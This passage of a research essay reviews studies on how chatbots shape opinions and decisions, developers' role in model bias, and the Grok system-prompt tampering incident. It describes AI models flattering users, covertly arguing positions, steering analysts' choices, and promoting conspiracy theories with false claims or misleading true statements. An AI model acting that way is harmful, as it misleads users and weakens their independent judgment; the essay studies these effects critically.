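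Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That is reasonable for chatbots that wait for a question, but less so for agents such as OpenAI's dots, which raise topics unprompted. His covert chatbot argued against people's existing beliefs, while CITP found that ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the user's side. His experiment therefore does not show what eight weeks of mild agreement would do.

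### Why the experiments disagree

The covert effect in Kalla's experiment is about a tenth the size of the effects in some of the shorter studies, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | What participants did | Did they have to engage with the topic? | When researchers measured the effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote with biased suggestions | Yes | After the writing task | About half a point on a scale of 1 to 5 |
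| Rahman and colleagues | Discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes | Yes | After writing advice, and again one task later | 0.37 to 0.51 SD, then nearly zero |
| Kalla, covert argument | Used a chatbot as they wished | No | After eight weeks | 0.034 SD |
| Kalla, open argument | Had one persuasive conversation | Yes | After that conversation | 0.36 SD |

The topic alone probably doesn't explain the difference. People who had an open conversation about the policy Kalla studied changed their views substantially, so those views were not fixed. Views on the death penalty also shifted in the co-writing experiments, though many Americans have long had firm opinions about it.

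However, people may be easier to influence when they are still forming a view. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to use its coding agent to evaluate a farm advice programme. They had to make four technical choices, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Anthropic had strengthened the agent's preferences for the experiment, and the analysts could hardly avoid the questions it was advising them on.

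The comparison with static text suggests that active writing might make the co-writing effect larger. But Kalla's open conversation had a large effect even though participants weren't asked to write an essay. People do still write replies in a conversation, and answering an argument takes more thought than skimming past it while looking for a spreadsheet formula.

Hiding the intent to persuade is also unlikely, by itself, to weaken an argument. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change how much it persuaded them. But a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't spend nine minutes listing reasons to support a tax. It may have to fit one or two points into an answer about something else, so the user would see far fewer claims than in an openly persuasive conversation.

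Timing probably explains part of the difference. Researchers usually measure the effects of writing or conversation within minutes, but some of Kalla's participants may have encountered a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 SD would fall to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert result.

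Fading and limited exposure could together explain the result. Suppose that a quarter of the covert group had one discussion as persuasive as the open conversation, and that 40% of its effect lasted until the survey. The average effect across the group would then be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. These assumptions are invented, and weak covert arguments that reached everybody could produce the same figure. Still, the large laboratory effects and the small field effect don't contradict each other. On present evidence, limited exposure seems the most likely main reason for the difference, because it is the clearest contrast between the two halves of Kalla's experiment.

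Repeated exposure might still have a larger effect than a single encounter. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. When the AI disagreed, they changed their response in about a third of cases. The interaction also increased the bias in their own judgments. But this is very different from a chatbot mentioning a tax policy twice in two months. Participants saw the AI's answer to the same question hundreds of times in one experiment, and few people have strong feelings about whether a set of faces looks more sad or more happy.

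### An experiment that could settle it

A new experiment could separate these explanations by controlling what Kalla left to the users. Participants would use a chatbot as they liked for eight weeks and also complete one small paid task with it each week, such as drafting a letter or checking a claim. Researchers would randomly assign each participant zero, one, four or eight tasks about a particular policy. Half the participants would write about the policy with biased suggestions, and the rest would read a finished answer containing the same points. Participants would be randomly assigned to take the final survey either on the day of the last task or a month later. Some would get a familiar policy and others an obscure one.

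If exposure is the main explanation, the effect should increase with the number of tasks about the policy. If active writing matters most, people who write should change their views more than people who read the same points equally often. If timing explains the difference, the effects should be large in the surveys on the last day and mostly gone a month later. A large effect for the obscure policy and almost none for the familiar one would suggest that the topic matters more than the evidence so far implies.

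This experiment would still use a planted bias. To test latent bias, researchers could give two groups the ordinary models of two developers and see whether the groups' opinions diverged. The difference would probably be small, so they would need many more people. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.034 standard deviations, they would need roughly 13,500 participants in each group, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for starting opinions.

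## Advice, delegated decisions and independent judgment

A chatbot can change how a person acts without changing her opinions. Suppose the resident in the housing example quarrels with a neighbour over the petition and shouts at him. She asks a chatbot whether she owes him an apology. She may follow its advice, or have it write a message and send that unchanged. After a year of relying on it this way, she may find it harder to judge a quarrel by herself.

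| Route | What goes in | What the system does | What changes in the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following advice | Her account of the quarrel | Judges who was at fault and recommends a response | Her view of her own conduct and what she intends to do |
| Handing over a step | A request for a message she can send | Chooses the tone, the reasons and how much to concede | What she does, even if her own view stays the same |
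| Losing practice | Many such requests over months | Answers each one | How well she judges when she has no chatbot to ask |

Following advice is not always delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno limit that term to consequential decisions made with little checking, comparison or thought. But even if the resident weighs the chatbot's advice carefully, it may be too favorable to her, because the chatbot has only her account of the quarrel.

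### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is hard to detect in advice about a quarrel because often no fact settles who was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

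The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans 48% more often than people did. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was at fault. The forum had ruled against the writer in every dispute, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of them.

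These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a clear side on 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the full set. The models, which included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, are also old by now.

Newer models may be less sycophantic. Anthropic examined a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which had new training data on guidance, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic was measuring its own product. Its rates also can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, because its classifier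 used different criteria.

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

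| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

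Sycophancy also affected what people wrote to the other person. After a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

The effect on willingness to repair was about a third as large for real conflicts as for the imagined ones in the first experiment. People know far more about their own quarrels, which may make them harder to influence. Cheng and colleagues also steered participants towards fairly minor conflicts, according to their 2025 preprint. Nobody knows whether serious conflicts would produce a larger or smaller effect.

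The lack of a neutral condition is a bigger problem. The experiments compare a model that approves of the user with one that disapproves, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. A neutral condition is hard to design because, as the researchers had found, participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. But without one, or a group that received no advice, the experiments can't show how much worse off people are for having asked.

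It is also unclear whether the change is always harmful, because someone who was in the right may have no reason to apologise. The forum had blamed the user in the imagined disputes, but no outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts.

Labelling a reply as human or AI did not change its effect on participants' judgments, although they trusted replies labelled as human more. A flattering friend could presumably do the same harm, which supports the view that AI continues older kinds of influence. Chatbots may still do more harm overall, because they endorsed users more often than people did and are available at any hour.

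Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model for similar questions. Many described that model as "objective" or "fair", and sycophancy had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. The resident might therefore consult a chatbot for an outside view and come away with her own view reinforced.

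### Handing over a decision

Experiments can't show how often people hand over decisions in everyday life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

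A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

- **Reality distortion potential** arises when the AI could give someone a false picture of the world, for instance by agreeing that the neighbour is conspiring against her.
- **Value judgment distortion potential** arises when she asks the AI to make a moral judgment for her, such as whether the neighbour is a bad person.
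- **Action distortion potential** arises when she leaves the AI to decide or do something that depends on her values, such as writing the message that ends the friendship.

Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to remove irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A further step grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

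Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each reached the severe level in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

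In the conversations about romantic messages, some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say, and it supplied exact wording, emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. Users rarely objected and often seemed to send the text unchanged. The distorted beliefs mostly came from Claude agreeing with what users already suspected rather than inventing facts. This suggests that a person can lose control of a decision without the model pushing her in a direction of its own.

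A small share of the transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages Claude had drafted.

The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. But classification errors could make them too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

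The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values. This may be because people find it easier to notice that they regret a message than that they hold a false belief.

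These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been delegating more, or fewer may have left feedback about technical failures as models made fewer simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

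The most important limitation is that a potential for disempowerment doesn't establish that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues point out that a patient's relationship with her doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls both her treatment and much of what she understands about it. Someone who sends an apology scripted by an AI may have wanted to apologise for weeks without finding the words. The transcripts don't show what happened next, or whether the person would otherwise have asked a friend to write it.

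### Whether people lose practice

There is less evidence about the long-term effects on people's own judgment. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects the capacity to deliberate. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study consulted Claude about nearly every daily decision, including whether to shower or eat first. However, people who already struggle with decisions may be more likely to depend on a chatbot, so these cases don't show that using one weakened their judgment.

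Most claims about reduced critical thinking rely on people's reports of their own effort. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. They may have relied on the AI too much, or sensibly saved their effort for tasks it did badly, but neither would show that they had become worse at thinking.

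Measured performance gives clearer evidence of harm, at least for students. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either no AI, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT or a version designed to give hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those given no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. The version with hints improved practice results even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as the group given no AI.

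The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, so people may fail to report real losses as well as report imaginary ones. But these teenagers were failing to acquire a skill, which is different from an adult losing one she has long used. It is also much harder to test whether someone has become worse at handling a quarrel than at mathematics, which has right answers.

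Some lost skills matter less than others. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. By that standard, losing the ability to tell when a neighbour is hurt would probably be disempowering, but forgetting how to format a formal letter would not.

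### When advice improves a decision

Whether AI advice helps depends partly on what the person would have done without it. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might otherwise sign a bad contract, and somebody awake at three in the morning may have nobody to call. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit posts by people who had turned to chatbots for emotional support. These users valued being able to talk at any time, without being judged or burdening a friend, and some used the chatbots to practise for difficult conversations with other people. The posts also describe dependency and unreliable advice, but they can't show how common the benefits or harms are.

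Some of the best evidence that AI can improve decisions comes from medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the research. The assistant checked the clinicians' decisions and alerted them to possible mistakes, but they could ignore the alerts. They therefore still had to form their own judgment, and they had the training to judge the alerts. A patient consulting a chatbot at home often lacks such training and doesn't have to form a judgment of their own.

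The sycophancy experiments can also be read hopefully. If disagreement from a model makes people more willing to apologise, advice can help them consider somebody else's side. Replies that did not flatter the user mentioned the other person's perspective more often. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that advice may also reveal options a person would have missed, but they cite no measurement of how often this happens.

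### Writing and deciding more alike

Advice that helps each individual could still make people more alike. This is called homogenisation, and the clearest measurements of it are in writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write, in English, an email asking their boss for leave and short pieces about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers did not tell the model to favour either culture.

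The similarity score between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A statistical program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for pieces written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than the 55% it could have got by always guessing "Indian". The emails contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes, so the AI's suggestions had probably changed the style as well as the subject matter.

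The suggestions influenced Indian writers more than Americans. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The suggestions also reduced writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and Indian writers used a wider range of words. Agarwal and colleagues treat the wider vocabulary as a move towards American style, but an individual writer might see it as an improvement.

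On average, about half of each Indian participant's text came from the AI, so some convergence was almost inevitable. Nobody tested whether participants still wrote that way afterwards, or whether their actual tastes had changed. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without it, but with numbers that small the difference could easily be due to chance. The similarity test compares every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The same 118 people therefore account for nearly 7,000 comparisons, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

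There is less evidence that people's opinions or reasoning are converging. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises a research review which argues that language models favour Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives and could standardise how people reason. The review draws on earlier studies and doesn't measure a change in the population. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which AI improved individuals' stories and ideas but made them more similar across people. Producing similar stories with the same tool doesn't necessarily mean people have started to think alike.

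A change in the average is also not enough for convergence. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, conversations with chatbots moved people towards personal values, but if everyone moved by the same amount, they would remain as different from one another as before. Sycophancy could even keep people apart, because a flattering chatbot might tell both the resident and her neighbour that they were right if each asked it about the quarrel.

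When a group all follows the same advice, its decisions can get worse even if the advice is good. Suppose five councillors vote on the flats, and each has a 20% chance of choosing the worse option. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will choose it about 6% of the time, because the others usually outvote those who are wrong. Now suppose they all follow a chatbot that is wrong only 10% of the time. Each councillor is wrong half as often as before, but the council now makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, because all five are wrong whenever the chatbot is.

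Researchers call this problem "algorithmic monoculture". Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say its severity would depend partly on how many companies provide the models, how similar their answers are and how closely people follow them. Using five different chatbots would protect the council only if their developers had not built the same mistakes into all of them.

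## How developers' choices set the direction of influence

According to premise 3, developers' choices determine which way a chatbot's answers lean. Whether five different chatbots would mislead the councillors in the same direction therefore depends on those choices. Developers make them at several stages, often without thinking about politics.

### One question through the stages of training

The first choice is which text a model learns from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English text from the public training data of three models and used other language models to sort it by political leaning. About 95% of the documents in the first stage of training were neutral or unrelated to politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. The left-leaning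 documents typically covered subjects such as affordable housing, while the right-leaning ones dealt more with markets and taxation. A model trained on this text may therefore have more material for describing the depot flats as affordable homes than for discussing their cost to taxpayers.

In post-training, the developer usually starts with example conversations that show the model how to answer. If an example answer about a housing plan discussed rents first, the model would learn to do the same. Olmo 3 is the only one of the three models with public data from every stage. Its example conversations contained less political material than the original text, but that material was more one-sided, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

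Raters influence the model next. If most of them prefer an answer about the depot that starts with the housing shortage to one that starts with crowded schools, the model's later answers will tend to start with the shortage too. Atari, Xue and colleagues point out in *Which Humans?* (2023) that societies disagree about what counts as harmful or offensive, so the preferences a company collects may depend on the country where it hires its raters.

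Many developers also write principles for raters, or for a model that does the rating. A principle against taking sides in local disputes would stop the chatbot from recommending the flats, but it would not determine which considerations come first in the answer. The system prompt can still change that order after training. For example, adding a line about the interests of existing residents might move traffic to the top.

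### Which stage matters most

Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. Ceron and colleagues tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as whether childcare should be free. Olmo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training, which mostly made its positions stronger. Across the three models, positions in the training text correlated strongly with positions in the answers, at 0.88 on average. But each correlation is based on only eight policy areas and doesn't establish that changing the text would change the answers.

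*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through its training and found that its measured proportion of bias rose from 17.8% after the first stage to 35.8% after the example conversations, 46.2% after training on preferred answers and 51.5% at the end. Just over half of the initial bias was of a kind that barely changed later. The final rise is surprising because the last stage of training for Olmo 3's chat version consists mainly of mathematics and code, according to Ceron and colleagues. A developer can apparently make a model more biased while trying to improve something else.

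*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) concludes that models' lean toward particular countries comes from post-training. Bladon and Bent compared seven small models from American, French and Chinese companies before and after post-training. In a typical scenario, one country's military aircraft strays into another country's airspace and is shot down, and the model has to pick the country that acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a preference for the first-named country or for a particular word would not be mistaken for a political one.

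Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to even-handed before post-training but favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from where their developer is based. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

The general pattern is less secure than the result for Qwen. Six out of seven is not statistically significant, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. A test that also took the size of the shifts into account was significant. However, Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China, and one of the other Chinese models behaved as if it had already had some post-training before the comparison. Bladon and Bent also concede that the earlier versions may have had leanings their test did not bring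 out.

These findings are compatible if the training text sets a model's views on welfare or migration and post-training has more effect on how it judges countries. Premise 3 doesn't depend on which stage matters more, because the same company usually selects the text and carries out the post-training. But a lean that comes from the training text would be harder to correct, since repeating the initial training costs far more than repeating post-training.

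### Models from different makers

A simpler approach is to compare finished models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. A typical first request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the researchers showed the model its own description and asked how its writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a political questionnaire is, and it can detect a lean that the model would not state if asked for its opinion.

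The researchers then labelled each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each position. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were less favourable to them. Russian models were relatively favourable to people associated with Russia or the Soviet Union. The contrast was sharpest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave much higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

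Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people who supported progressive causes, while xAI's Grok preferred those who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model favoured central planning more than Alibaba's did. The researchers suggest this may be because Baidu builds for the domestic market, while Alibaba also competes abroad.

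The paper's title claims more than its method can show. A model from China may differ from an American one because of its training text, its raters, the law or its maker's opinions, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. The models they tested also date from late 2024. Bladon and Bent found a similar split between Chinese and Western makers in 2026, but they tested smaller models, several of which were at least as old.

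Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and trust. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most like those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least like those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70).

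The similarity extended beyond opinions to how people group things. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, people in Western countries tend to choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing. People elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices on such questions were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

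That version of GPT is now very old, but later work supports the same conclusion. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person" and found that the replies fell among those of Catholic European countries on a standard map of national values. The replies also varied much less than real people's do.

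### When somebody changes the answers

An incident at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, comes closer to showing what happens when one company changes one thing than comparisons between models can. For several hours on 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to X users who had asked about something else. One user wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary (Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*), and another asked how often HBO had changed its name (SpaceDaily).

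In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said the change violated its policies and that it would publish Grok's system prompts for public review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the change had bypassed its normal review process. SpaceDaily notes that Musk himself had accused South African leaders of promoting genocide, but that does not establish who made the change or why.

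The incident is strong evidence that a few lines of text can redirect a widely used chatbot without retraining. It is weaker evidence about developers' values, because by xAI's account the change went against the company's wishes. People noticed within hours only because Grok raised the subject in conversations about baseball. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have had little reason to suspect it.

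Restrictions on Chinese models are deliberate and lasting, and they come from regulators as well as developers. An AI service in China must register with the country's internet regulator before its public launch, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. CEIAS reports that they refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with at most 3% for Western models.

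The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu drew up their questions in June 2023, and today's models may behave differently. Users at least know that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but they may take a short or inaccurate answer as all there is to know.

### The same instruction, four companies' models

To test premise 3 properly, researchers must randomly assign people to models that developers have trained differently. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in the last of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with a model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either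 for or against it.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, produced almost the same results, 11.9 and 12.9 points. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims, and they ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

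In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but it now raised belief by only 4.6 when it argued for one. There were two reasons for this:

- In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not promote the theory as instructed. It often began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points.
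- In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction.

Some of the remaining effect came from paltering, in which the model arranged true statements to give a false impression. A rule about accuracy does little to prevent this.

The fourth experiment compared recent models from four companies. The models all had their normal safeguards and received the same instructions, which allowed them to invent evidence.

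| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | How often it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was instructed to promote. As a result, the same instruction raised belief by 23 points in people who talked to one company's model and lowered it by 14 points in people who talked to another's. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the developer can determine the direction of influence even when someone else writes the instructions.

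The models differed in how readily they would mislead people on request, which is not the same as having different opinions about chemtrails. Models from the same company also differed, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had promoted conspiracy theories as willingly as any of the others. Costello and colleagues argue that resistance like GPT-5.2's has to be designed in, because models of similar ability from other companies lacked it. Requiring models to be accurate also settles more here than it would for the bus depot, since a fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false.

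### What developers do not control

Sceptics of premise 3 can point out that developers did not, in any ordinary sense, choose much of the lean in current models. Ceron and colleagues deliberately picked three models whose training texts did not overlap, and found that the political positions in those texts were nearly the same. Different companies had collected and filtered web text in different ways, but this had little effect on its overall politics. A developer who uses whatever text is available will get roughly the same lean as other developers.

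OpenAI's GPT-3 had a cultural bias before the company had done much to shape its answers. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which an early version summarised texts from several countries. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted these distortions, but more than 93% of the model's training text was in English, much of it American. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so their examples show that such distortions happened but not how often.

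Governments can also influence a model without the developer's cooperation, by publishing large amounts of their own material online. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when the question is in Chinese than when it is in English, and links this to state media in the training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’...*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models affected. Both come from companies in California, not China, so the developer's values are not the only ones that reach the user.

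Post-training doesn't always have the expected result either. Yi, one of the four Chinese models that Bladon and Bent tested, moved slightly against China. The same technique that makes a model helpful can also make it sycophantic.

Users also influence the answers, sometimes without meaning to. Qwen favoured China by about 18 to 1 when Bladon and Bent asked in English, but by only about 2.4 to 1 when they asked in French. On that measure, switching languages removed about two-thirds of the preference for China that post-training had added, though the French scenarios were machine translations, which may account for some of the difference. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had a similar but much smaller effect, shifting answers slightly towards each user's own party.

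These objections rule out a strong version of premise 3, in which a chatbot's answers faithfully copy its developer's opinions. They are weaker against the claim that the direction of influence depends on developers' choices. A company that doesn't adjust for the web's lean still decides which text to use and whether to test the result. How much a user's wording can change a model's answers also depends on its training. When Costello and colleagues explicitly permitted GPT-5.2 to lie, it still mostly argued for the truth.

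### Responsibility for a lean nobody intended

Suppose a company sells kitchen scales that read 5% too heavy because of a weak spring. Nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone, and in the first week it would be unfair to accuse it of cheating. But once it has tested the scales, or could easily have done so, it is responsible for continuing to sell them.

Developers are in a similar position because they can discover a lean much more easily than users can. The resident sees one answer about one depot, while the developer can ask its model about a thousand housing plans, vary the wording and compare the results with an earlier version's. Developers are also usually the only ones who can remove a lean at its source. A user can ask for the other side, but only if she suspects it is missing, and in the experiments with biased writing assistants, even a warning did not protect people.

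Nobody can check a model's lean the way they can check a scale with a one-kilogram weight, because the question about the depot has no standard answer. Buyl and colleagues go further and argue that neutrality is itself a cultural idea, so they describe differences between models without calling any of them biased. Copying users' views would not solve the problem either. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) examines whether models that match the values of less Western populations also give more answers that violate human rights, and argues that developers have to balance cultural diversity against those rights.

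Every model leans in some direction, so a lean alone does not put a developer at fault. The developer's duty is to find out which way its model leans and to keep only leans it could defend to the people affected. This is a weaker duty than neutrality, but it applies whether or not anyone intended the lean.

Intention still affects the kind of fault. Someone who secretly adds a political instruction to a system prompt is trying to manipulate people, while a company that never checked how its model describes immigrants is at worst negligent. The resident gets the same answer either way, and the slant caused by negligence may last longer because there is no hidden instruction for a colleague to find and report.

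Responsibility also depends on a company's alternatives, and a Chinese developer that needs official approval to launch has fewer than an American one. A developer whose customer writes a slanted system prompt shares the blame with that customer. But ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as outsiders publish more measurements. Alibaba could reasonably say it never meant Qwen to favour China by 18 to 1. Now that Bladon and Bent have published that figure, it would need another reason for leaving the same bias in a later version.

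## Whether small effects add up across a society

A company can be at fault for its model's lean even if the lean has almost no effect on the country where people use the model. Most of the experiments measured how much people's views changed when they were already engaging with an AI on a particular subject. The effect on a whole society also depends on how many people engage with AI in this way, how long the change lasts and what else they hear.

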